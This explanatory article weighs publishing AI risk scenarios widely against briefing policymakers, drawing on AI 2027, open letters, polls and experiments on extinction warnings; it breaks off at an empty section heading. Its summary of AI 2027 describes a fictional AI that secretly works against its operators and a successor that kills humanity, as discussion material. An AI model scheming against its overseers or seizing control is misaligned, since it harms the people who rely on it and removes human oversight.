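# Publishing AI Risk Scenarios Widely: Effects on Public Debate, Alarm and Policy

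## What AI risk scenarios are and what is disputed about publishing them

An AI risk scenario is a published account, usually a dated narrative, of how the development of artificial intelligence could lead to serious harm. A prominent example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, published on its website in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo (formerly of OpenAI), Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. The story is divided into dated entries, such as "Mid 2025" and "Late 2026", with one for nearly every month of 2027. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up its own AI research while a Chinese rival trails a few months behind. By September 2027 the newest system, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human and is secretly working against the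 people who run it. A whistleblower leaks the evidence in October, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using the system. The reader then chooses between two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, and in 2030 a successor system wipes out humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee reins in Agent-4 and researchers build safer systems. Humanity survives, but the same small committee controls the AIs and may or may not hand that control back.

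The dispute is about who should read AI risk scenarios. Wide publication addresses a warning to the general public through websites, books, video, the press or open letters, while targeted engagement takes the same concerns directly to legislators, officials or company leaders in briefings, testimony or exercises. One group can do both. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, its staff have run more than 30 rounds of a four-hour tabletop exercise in which 8 to 14 people play out the arrival of advanced AI, and congressional staffers have taken part. A message that suits one audience may put off the other. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes an ongoing disagreement between people who want to keep good relations with government and industry and people who think the public is ready for blunt speech.

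### Scenarios, forecasts, letters and books

A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen, so it can be checked once its date has passed. One sceptic, Diego Basch, has a $100 bet with the AI Futures Project that no AI will outdo the best human programmers, at greater speed and lower cost, by the end of 2028. A scenario in the strict sense can't be the subject of such a bet, because it makes no claim about how likely its events are. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations panel on climate science, distinguishes forecasts, which "indicate outcomes considered most likely", from scenarios, which are "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods".

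The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) fits that definition. The office combined six uncertainties, including how fast AI improves, how many jobs it displaces and whether it stays controllable, into five contrasting futures. It declined to estimate how likely each one is, and it left out any intervention by the UK government so that officials could test their own policies against each future. In the most extreme future, "Take-Off", misaligned systems (those whose goals differ from what their makers intended) pose severe risks. Anyone can read the document online, but the office wrote it for policymakers and spreads it through briefings, workshops and guidance, so it is much closer to targeted engagement than to wide publication.

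*AI 2027* is a scenario intended as a forecast, with the stated goal of "predictive accuracy". Its authors wrote it one period at a time, asking what would plausibly come next, then scrapped the result and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. But a story this detailed has almost no chance of coming true as told, because each added detail could turn out to be wrong. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledged that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks working through specifics is worth the lower chance of being right.

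The same arithmetic explains the title. Suppose a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and a wave of public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening and slowing AI down. Each one probably won't happen, so the most likely story leaves out all three. Yet if they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so some delay is more likely than not. The AI Futures Project used these figures to explain why 2027 was its modal, or most likely, year for human-level AI, while its authors' medians, the dates by which they put the odds at even, were later. Readers who conclude that the authors expected catastrophe on the scenario's dates have misread them, though the title does little to prevent this. In November 2025 the authors added a note to prevent that misunderstanding.

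The two endings invite a misreading of their own, since two buttons on a page look like even odds. The authors wrote the race ending first, as what seemed most plausible to them, and only then looked for a branch in which humans stay in control. Max Harms, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, called the race ending the only realistic path on offer and the slowdown "an exercise in hope". (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI.)

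*AI 2027* states that it is not a "recommendation or exhortation", and repeats the disclaimer just before the story splits and at the close of the slowdown ending. Its authors also hoped to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards good outcomes, which is a purpose beyond accuracy. Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, suggested that the scenario could be read as a forecast or as speculative fiction meant to win converts, and recommended both readings. By July 2026 Larsen was presenting a further essay that does make recommendations. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that these included an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. The disclaimer is therefore fair to the 2025 text but describes the group's later work less well.

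Open letters contain signatures and often a demand, but little or no story. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a single 22-word sentence saying that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement asked for no particular measure, which may be why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said the aim was to "open up discussion".

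In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue over 272 pages that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and they call for an immediate halt. The book includes an extinction scenario, but only as one possible illustration, so a critic who finds it far-fetched still has to answer the argument. *AI 2027*, by contrast, relies mostly on its story and puts the argument in expandable boxes and supplements.

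These differences affect what counts as failure. If no lab paused, the 2023 pause letter missed its stated goal, but we can't infer from that whether the extinction statement opened up discussion or whether *AI 2027* is accurate.

Scenarios also differ in the kind of harm they describe. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Present harms are those people already experience or expect soon, such as job loss, bias, misinformation or harm to children. Some of the most widely read scenarios concern only present harms.

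### From attention to policy

People who disagree about whether publishing a warning "works" are often judging different outcomes. One cites the number of readers, another a poll, and a third the absence of any law.

| Link | What has to happen | What would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | People come across the warning | Visits, views, sales, press coverage |
| Belief | They come to think the danger likelier or more serious | Readers and comparable non-readers answer the same question differently |
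| Salience | They rank the issue high among the problems they think important | Unprompted answers about the most important problem |
| Mobilisation | They act on the concern | Signatures, messages to representatives, protests |
| Policy uptake | Decision-makers use the warning, from citing it to adopting a measure because of it | Speeches, testimony, bills, and the reasons officials give |
| Fit | The measure would reduce the danger that the warning described | Applying the measure to the case in the scenario |

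Success at one link does not imply success at the next, so a widely seen piece may still persuade few people. Fortune (2026) reported that a single essay about AI's threat to jobs got 85 million views on one social media platform, but a view can be someone scrolling past. *AI 2027* drew almost a million visitors in its first few weeks. Even if all of them had been American and fully convinced, they would have made up only about 0.3% of the country, or three people in a poll of a thousand.

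Far more people say they worry about AI when a pollster raises it than rank it as a top issue. How high people rank an issue is called its salience. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. Two years later, the AI Futures Project predicted that only 4% would name AI when Gallup, the polling company, asks in 2027 for the country's most important problem. It predicted this partly because answers to this question hardly change, even for issues that worry many people. Climate change had scored 1% the month before. Both figures can be right because they measure different things, but salience is more useful to a politician who wants to know what will decide votes.

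*AI 2027* itself depicts a fictional version of the whole chain, from attention, belief and salience to government action. The October 2027 leak leads to a massive backlash, subpoenas from Congress and 20% of Americans naming AI as the top problem, which is about as strong a response as a campaigner could want. The government then sets up an oversight committee, which votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 the other way in the slowdown ending. *AI 2027* attributes the slowdown vote to public pressure and the members' own fears. But the public reaction before the vote is identical in both endings, and the outcome depends on two members changing their minds. The story isn't evidence about the real world, but *AI 2027* appears to treat public alarm as helpful without being enough to guarantee a slowdown.

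The story also illustrates well how policy can fail to fit the risk. Even in the slowdown ending, Congress responds to the anti-AI mood with a round of payments to displaced workers, which does nothing about a disloyal AI system. Earlier, OpenBrain agrees to let Britain's AI Security Institute examine its models before "deployment", then defines the word to cover only release outside the company. Agent-4 is never released, so the agreement never applies to it, although anyone counting policy wins would have included the agreement.

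A warning can also have an effect without changing public opinion. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that if events move as fast as in the scenario, there will be no time for a grassroots campaign or legislation, and safety will depend on company insiders. He hoped that researchers deciding whether to let AI systems think in a form humans cannot read would remember that this choice doomed humanity in the story. That requires only a few of the right readers, so flat polls are weak evidence that a scenario had no effect.

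Harm can arise at any link, whatever happens at the others. A reader may lose sleep over a scenario that no official ever opens. In the race ending, the public eventually ignores accurate warnings because earlier ones about bioweapons and disinformation had not come true. That kind of harm from publication would appear only years later.

### Alarm and misdirected effort as claims that can be tested

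A common complaint about wide publication is that it spreads alarm. This is hard to assess without saying what kind of alarm is meant, since people who publish warnings want their readers to worry. The complaint can mean that readers become anxious and stay anxious without learning or doing anything as a result. Researchers could test this by giving a scenario to a random half of a group. The complaint would be supported if, a month later, that half had worse anxiety or sleep than the other half but knew no more and had taken no extra action. Anxiety that faded within days, or that came with more letters to representatives, would count against it.

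Alarm can also mean that readers come to think the danger is larger or nearer than the evidence warrants. Measuring this would require knowing the true size of existential risk, which experts disagree about. A more modest test is to compare readers' beliefs with the authors' own. By that test, *AI 2027* has misled its readers if most of them finish it certain that superhuman AI will arrive in 2027, because its authors considered dates well past that year plausible.

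A case from financial markets comes with price data but is no easier to interpret. In February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment newsletter, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a mock memo from June 2028 prefaced with the words "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, as Lichtenberg (2026) summarised it, AI has displaced white-collar workers en masse, the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% and unemployment has reached 10.2%. Real shares dipped that week, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that self-published fiction was part of the cause, perhaps for the first time. The fall would look like alarm if it was concentrated in the kinds of company the memo described, came on a day without other bad news, and reversed once traders had read the rebuttal from the trading firm Citadel Securities. The memo would be irrelevant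 if other news explained the fall, and useful if later earnings justified it.

The charge of misdirected effort is that warnings send money, staff and legislative time to the wrong place. Critics who work on present harms fear that talk of extinction crowds out attention to those harms. If they are right, people who have just read an extinction warning should rate job loss or bias as less important than a comparison group does, and legislators who take up existential risk should drop other AI bills. If concern about both rises together, the charge fails. The pause letter evidently presented the two concerns as compatible, since it listed propaganda and automated jobs next to loss of control of civilisation.

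A scenario can also prompt measures that miss the danger or make it worse. One about a race with China might persuade a government to race harder, and a sign of this would be officials citing it in favour of faster development. Measures aimed at the causes of the danger in the story would suggest that the effort was better directed. Whether a measure addresses those causes can depend on its details. On the day *AI 2027* appeared, *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025), from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that Larsen had founded, urged everyone from policymakers to the general public to absorb it and promoted national security audits of the most advanced AI systems. Such audits would be relevant to the danger in the story if auditors saw a system before the company used it internally, but audits held only before public release would repeat the fictional British mistake.

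Experiments, polls and case histories all bear on these questions, but each has limits. An experiment that assigns a warning at random gives the clearest evidence that the warning changed people's answers. However, it usually tests one short text on one occasion, with no rival message and no months of repetition, and the participants are seldom legislators. A poll shows what a whole population thinks and, if pollsters repeat the wording, how that changes. It cannot show why, because the years since 2023 brought better chatbots and news of layoffs along with the warnings. A case history follows a real document to a real decision, so it can cover the later links of the chain, but it lacks a comparison. A minister who quotes *AI 2027* in a speech may have held the same view before reading it, and officials who read it and were unmoved leave no record to study.

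## The arguments for wide publication and for working with decision-makers

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked who the group's intended audience was, since none of its readers seemed to run a branch of government. The group replied that its first priority is getting the ideas right, its second is explaining them clearly to a wide audience, and "targeting specific powerful groups is maybe third priority". It added that its staff do talk to people in government and that it was open to changing the order. Another reader thought this was inconsistent with the group's forecast, because people who expect an upheaval within a few years should be setting up a lobbying organisation now. The group replied that its skill is prediction and that other people will do advocacy better. That is a reasonable answer for one small nonprofit, but it doesn't address what everyone else should do.

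### The case for telling everyone

One argument for wide publication is that AI companies are exposing everyone to a risk, and people are entitled to judge the risks that others impose on them, which they can't do if they haven't heard of them. This argument doesn't depend on what publication achieves. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted their systems. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists are deciding how much risk is tolerable, when that should be decided through democratic deliberation. Technologists and the public can have very different standards. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% chance of catastrophe can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would accept a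 10% risk from a plane or a drug.

An opponent of wide publication can accept that people have a right to know about the risks and still argue that briefing legislators might satisfy it, just as few passengers read an aircraft's safety case and most leave that to regulators. People outside the lab can also easily misread a warning. They may, for example, take the 10% figure for a measured failure rate. But delegation works only if the regulator has the power to say no, and people who don't know about a risk are unlikely to demand such a regulator. These objections therefore count against careless or overdramatic warnings more than against publishing.

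Another argument is that open criticism improves the scenario. The AI Futures Project thinks people should usually publish their policy proposals, along with the scenarios that test them. Authors can't predict who might spot a mistake, but publication lets those people find the text. One commenter on the group's blog, who had worked on hardware for decades, objected that chip factories and robots improve one physical prototype at a time, however fast software advances. He suggested that the authors, whom he took to be software people, recruit someone like him.

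That criticism is useful, but getting it doesn't require a million readers. *AI 2027* drew on wide consultation before publication, and a few hardware engineers could have reviewed the draft as well. Corrections also spread less well than the original. When the *AI 2027* team told the same commenter that its median dates were later than 2027, he replied that the number had become the team's claim to fame anyway.

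Campaigners also argue that making AI risk prominent would weaken the industry's advantage by bringing more people into the debate. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider suggested that business groups tend to beat ordinary citizens when a conflict is narrow and few people are watching. If he was right, quiet discussions of AI rules favour the industry, which already has far better access to policymakers. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, cites a count of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission staff held in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society.

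The best-known evidence on who influences American policy comes from Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes. For each question, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th income percentile, using the latter to represent economic elites. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side, then checked whether the change happened within four years. Each group's preferences predicted the outcome when tested alone, with coefficients of 0.64 for average citizens, 0.81 for elites and 0.59 for interest groups. When all three were in one model, the coefficient for average citizens dropped to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while those for elites and interest groups were little changed at 0.76 and 0.56.

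This finding weakens the case for going public, even though it shows organised interests winning. Pollsters ask about issues that people have heard of, and Gilens and Page note that their cases tend to be relatively salient, so the study doesn't test Schattschneider's claim about obscure issues. If its main result is right, ordinary people have little independent influence even on prominent issues, and campaigners would have more reason to lobby the affluent than to appeal to the public.

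Criticism of the study strengthens the case for public campaigning. Bashir (2015) argued that the preferences of average and affluent Americans are so closely correlated (0.78) that it is hard to tell from the study's model whose preferences mattered. When he simulated data in which average citizens had real influence, with a true coefficient of about 0.4, the method still estimated it at essentially zero in more than a fifth of trials. He also found that on the 185 questions where the two income groups took opposite sides, average citizens got the outcome they wanted 47% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with domination by elites. Bashir disputes that the study reliably measured the advantages of the wealthy, but he doesn't deny that they have them.

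In his data, changes that at least 80% of median-income Americans wanted still happened only 47% of the time, and when these Americans disagreed with the affluent, they were more likely to be defending the status quo. Public opinion may therefore be better at blocking changes than at starting them. The 2025 proposal for a federal moratorium on state AI laws fits this pattern, since 99 senators voted to strike it down after what looked like real public opposition. Campaigners for a mandatory slowdown of AI development would need a new law, so they would have to overcome the status quo.

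Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a global halt to the development of the most advanced models, has turned the argument from power into a strategy. She thinks people worried about AI have relied too much on the "inside game" of jobs in labs and government and neglected the "outside game" of public pressure. She argues that voters who care would give politicians some protection against the industry lobby, and that companies needing to repair their image would be readier to let outsiders examine their models. In her view, demanding a pause also shifts the burden of proof to the companies, which would have to show that their systems are safe before continuing. She draws on her experience in animal advocacy, where one organisation celebrated a meat producer's investment in a clean-meat startup while another attacked the same producer on social media.

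Elmore's strategy needs large numbers of people, but they have been slow to turn up. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) quoted her as saying that PauseAI's protests are small because people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". If she is right, a movement big enough to frighten politicians will consist mostly of people who dislike AI for other reasons.

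### The case for persuading the people who decide

The CeSIA essay argues for targeted engagement. Its author estimates that between 100 and 1,000 people have most of the influence over AI policy worldwide, and that a majority of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. With such a small audience, advocates can adapt the message to each person and repeat it. The essay describes four stages of engagement: knowing that serious people see a big problem, being convinced of it, pushing for safety, and continuing to push even when it means giving something up. By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress (about 7%) had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, but the author counted roughly three at the final stage. The author runs an organisation that does this work and tells readers to give the argument less weight for that reason.

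However, groups can brief the right people and still leave out the warning, as an example in the CeSIA essay shows. Around ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a public call for red lines on AI, prepared a joint submission to an international consultation. They worried that officials would stop reading if they saw a risk they didn't believe in, so the final text named no specific risk, and CeSIA declined to sign it.

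Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that a public movement would probably do more harm than good. He reasoned that complicated arguments about loss of control wouldn't attract enough people, so organisers would have to draw on worries about jobs, the environment, inequality and big technology companies. People who joined over these worries would outnumber those who joined because of existential risk, and their demands would gradually come to dominate.

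Leicht's other premise is that nobody knows yet which policies would work, and the right ones keep changing. A movement founded on a pause at the level of GPT-4, or on a fixed threshold of computing power, would already be campaigning for something unworkable. Experts can drop a bad proposal quickly, but a change of goals can feel like betrayal to the members of a movement. Road safety campaigners moved from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see the number of deaths, but there is no such number for the risk of extinction. Politicians could then satisfy a general demand for "AI regulation" with measures that do nothing about the danger.

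Elmore answers that legislatures write the details of laws whatever campaigners propose, so the public's job is to say what a law should achieve, and that "pause" is hard to misread in a harmful way. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that technical and policy people underestimate how well the public can grasp complex topics. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) went further, suggesting that a broader base may be the field's only way to get what it wants. These arguments don't fully resolve the problem of changing policies, since a pause could be the right demand one year and the wrong one three years later. Elmore herself concedes that better algorithms might accumulate during a pause and make the next big training run more dangerous.

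Leicht's warning about credibility can also be used against his own side. He thinks the moratorium failed partly because senators believed the opposition was spontaneous, and that they would have ignored it if they had traced it to a campaign with wealthy funders. In his view, politicians treat 5,000 activists as a sign of a wider mood, and the sign is worthless if somebody organised them. If so, real public concern is valuable, and people have to hear about a risk before they can worry about it. Publishing a scenario and letting readers draw their own conclusions is very different from recruiting them. Leicht does object to policy groups taking advantage of a popular book's success, but his argument is strongest against manufactured movements. He would prefer small groups with narrow causes, such as artists concerned about copyright or young people campaigning against AI-generated abuse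 images.

Polarisation worries both camps. Elmore calls it the biggest downside of public advocacy, and says that if Donald Trump announced he wanted to pause AI, many of his opponents would immediately turn against the idea. Her colleague Felix De Simone, who used to work on environmental policy, cited the polarisation of climate change in the United States as the outcome to avoid. The usual defence is that AI will become partisan whatever campaigners do, and the CeSIA essay says it already has. This isn't a very good defence, because a somewhat partisan issue can become more so, and a measure's chance of support from both parties is easier to lose than to regain.

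The remaining worry is guilt by association. Most activists condemn violence and PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, but a movement can't control everyone who acts in its name. Leicht expects officials to blame careful policy organisations for whatever the most extreme protesters do. Research on other movements is more mixed. Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads, was unpopular, yet Social Change Lab credits it with making home insulation a prominent issue, and moderate groups then won changes in policy. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates as long as the public sees the two as clearly separate, but he argues that nobody will see AI campaigners and AI policy groups that way because they often have the same funders. That seems plausible for officials in Washington, who already track the funding, but less so for newspaper readers who haven't heard of the campaigners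 or the policy groups.

### Distraction and advertising

Some critics object to the warnings themselves, whoever the audience is. Their objections grew after September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The science writer Philip Ball thought journalists had been far too credulous. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he argued that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of debate, and that interviewers assume anyone who builds the technology must know where it is heading. He would rather challenge the framing than argue about probabilities.

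Combined with the premise that public attention is limited, Ball's complaint becomes the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms. Each premise is open to doubt. Ball's own examples of earlier warnings include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI, and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely. Attention to one harm may also bring attention to others. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites an essay in which Erich Grunewald argues that concern about extinction probably hasn't distracted from current harms.

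Until recently, extinction seemed to be the topic crowded out among people who take part in policy discussions. The CeSIA essay reports a search of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance. The word "cyber" appeared in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Word counts are crude, and these predate the publicity of September 2026, but they suggest that extinction had not come to dominate the debate. Experiments on readers test more directly whether attention to extinction crowds out other concerns.

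Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, has a different complaint, that warnings about AI can work as advertisements for it. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that companies hoping to be the most valuable in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a product that could end civilisation. Coxon had insisted that his post was not a marketing stunt, but Serazio answers that a warning can have this effect even when it is sincere, correct and not intended as marketing.

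Serazio grants that the risks may be real, so his argument gives no reason to disbelieve a warning. It also fits some warnings much better than others. A chief executive who calls his product dangerous and keeps selling it may well gain from the remark, but Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut the whole industry down, which is unlikely to be meant as advertising. Serazio also describes AI as deeply unpopular, so if the warnings are advertising, they aren't working on the public. They might still work on investors. To find out, researchers would have to test whether reading a scenario makes people more willing to buy AI products or shares.

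### Is silence still an option?

If warnings do attract investors, they are what Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls an attention hazard: a risk that comes from drawing attention to a potent idea, even one that is already public. His example is defence against biological attack. An enemy has to search through countless ways to do harm, and a country that loudly worries about viruses shows its enemies where to look. A new AI scenario could therefore add to the risk even though *AI 2027* has already had a huge audience.

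The hazard arises only if a scenario reaches someone who would act on the idea and hadn't already noticed it. The leading AI companies already know the idea, since they openly say they intend to build superintelligence. A government that had never considered using AI to speed up AI research might act on it, and *AI 2027* could teach it that a lead of a few months is decisive. The danger presumably shrinks as more governments learn of the idea, so the tenth scenario about a race with China adds less danger than the first did. Keeping quiet also has risks. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. His paper covers only true information, so the harm that a false scenario can do needs a separate argument.

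Another of Bostrom's categories, the evocation hazard, fits scenarios better. This hazard comes from how something is presented, because a vivid description can set off psychological processes that dry prose does not. It applies fully to material already in circulation, since everyone who retells the story chooses how to tell it.

The unilateralist's curse is a problem with letting each group decide alone whether to publish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can take some step alone. Each makes an honest, unbiased but imperfect estimate of the step's value. The most optimistic person acts, so the group acts too often. Suppose that publishing a scenario would be harmful, with a value of −1, and that each group's estimate has a normally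 distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single group then has about a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is a good idea. With four independent groups, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50%. With 20 groups it is about 97%.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone hold back, for instance by taking a majority vote and respecting the result. This principle is much less relevant now than it was before anyone had published a detailed scenario, because silence fails as soon as one group breaks it, and several have. A group deciding today can only choose whether to add one more scenario. The value of doing so depends on how good the scenario is and who wrote it, whereas their model assumes that the value is the same whoever acts. The unilateralist's curse still applies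 to steps nobody has yet taken, such as a new and more extreme kind of protest that most campaigners think would be a disaster.

Even where the model fits, its remedy, conformity, is disputable. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour it, since most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a blog post replying to them, argues that loyalty, conformity and fear of punishment already hold people back too much. One commenter on the post observed that the curse depends on everyone pursuing the common good, which is a lot to assume about a group that includes AI companies. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the decision affects. For a risk of extinction that means the entire public, and asking people whether they want to hear about a danger requires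 telling them about it.

### An illustrative calculation

A small model makes it easier to see where the two camps disagree. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of anything. Let the value of a strategy be

q·s·V − h·C

where q is the chance that the warning reaches the political agenda, s is the share of the resulting measures that fit the danger, V is the value of measures that fit, h is the chance of a backlash and C is its cost. Set V and C at 100.

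Suppose wide publication has a 10% chance of reaching the agenda, 40% of the resulting measures fit the danger, and the chance of a backlash is 5%. If measures that fit score 100 and a backlash scores −100, the expected value of wide publication is 0.10 × 0.4 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 4 − 5 = −1. Targeted engagement has a 4% chance of reaching the agenda, but 80% of the measures fit and the chance of a backlash is 1%, so its expected value is 0.04 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 = 3.2 − 1 = 2.2.

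Leicht argues that poor proposals will capture a movement, which would make s low. If public campaigns could push s above 0.72, wide publication would score higher than targeted engagement, because 10 × 0.72 − 5 = 2.2, the score for targeted engagement. Someone who shares Elmore's optimism about a simple demand might think that possible. Reducing the backlash could also put publication ahead, but h would have to fall from 5% to below 1.8%. Self-censorship by insiders would not put it ahead with these numbers, because even if none of the measures that came out of briefings fitted the danger, briefings would score −1, the same as publication. The formula leaves out people's right to judge risks imposed on them, so anyone who gives that right much weight could reasonably choose to publish at −1.

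The calculation so far treats the two strategies as alternatives that don't affect each other. But a minister is more likely to listen to a briefing on a subject that voters are asking about, so publication may also raise q for briefings. Leicht fears the opposite, that campaigners who seem embarrassing will make decision-makers less willing to listen to anyone on the subject. The table adds the two strategies' values without adjusting for cases in which both succeed.

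| Strategy | q for briefings | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Briefings alone | 0.04 | 2.2 |
| Both, with no effect on each other | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| Both, and publicity opens doors | 0.08 | 4.4 |
| Both, and publicity closes doors | 0.02 | −0.4 |

Publication by itself subtracts 1 from the total, and each additional percentage point of q for briefings adds 0.8. So publication raises the total if it increases q for briefings from 4% to more than 5.25%. It could do so even if Leicht's other worry is partly right. If publicity doubled q for briefings but cut the share of fitting measures from 80% to 60%, the total would be 2.8, still better than briefings alone.

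The CeSIA essay calls persuading policymakers and putting public pressure on them "mostly independent". If so, the effect on q would be close to zero, which would favour briefings alone. But the essay also describes a president's views as roughly the average of his advisers' views, and says that the media and the advisers' surroundings shape what they think. If that is true, the required increase of 1.25 percentage points seems plausible.

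## Experiments on whether warnings change what people believe

The arguments for publishing warnings and for private briefings both depend on warnings being able to change people's minds. Several research groups have tested whether they do since 2022.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

The largest test so far addresses the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made that complaint when it urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and questioned 3,000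 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

In each experiment, three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, and a control group read nothing. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same for all three groups.

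In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rate how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each kind of harm. This question combines what AI will do with what it could do, and someone can believe that AI could wipe out humanity but probably won't. So in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions. The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by luck, so they adjusted the P values upwards. By convention, an adjusted value below 0.05 counts as significant.

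| What people rated | Scale | Month | Change | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | February | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
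| | 1–10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines raised concern about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Nearly all the ratings of present harms also rose slightly, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted readers from those harms. The exception was the rating of impact in May, which fell by an amount that narrowly missed significance. This result is the most consistent with distraction, because bias or job loss may well seem smaller to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But it didn't recur in June, when the sample was larger. Based on a calculation from the June coefficients and P values, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point ratings of present harms is unlikely.

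Participants were randomly assigned what to read, so the results can't be explained by worried people seeking out worrying headlines or by that week's news. Even after reading about extinction, participants also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms more likely. The theory that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms therefore seems wrong about readers' immediate reactions.

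However, a respondent can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, whereas an editor has one front page, a foundation has a fixed budget and a legislative committee has limited days for hearings. Critics who complain of distraction mostly worry about how that space, money and time are divided, which the experiments didn't measure. Nor did the experiments test what happens when people see such headlines every week for years. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes's wording is more cautious than the paper's title. Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense" of attention to present ones.

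Government actions in late 2023 provide mixed evidence. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. The British government's AI summit, held days later, concentrated on catastrophic risks, though its organisers said other forums were better suited to present harms. Neither case shows what would have happened without the warnings.

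### Longer texts, frightening tone and early dates

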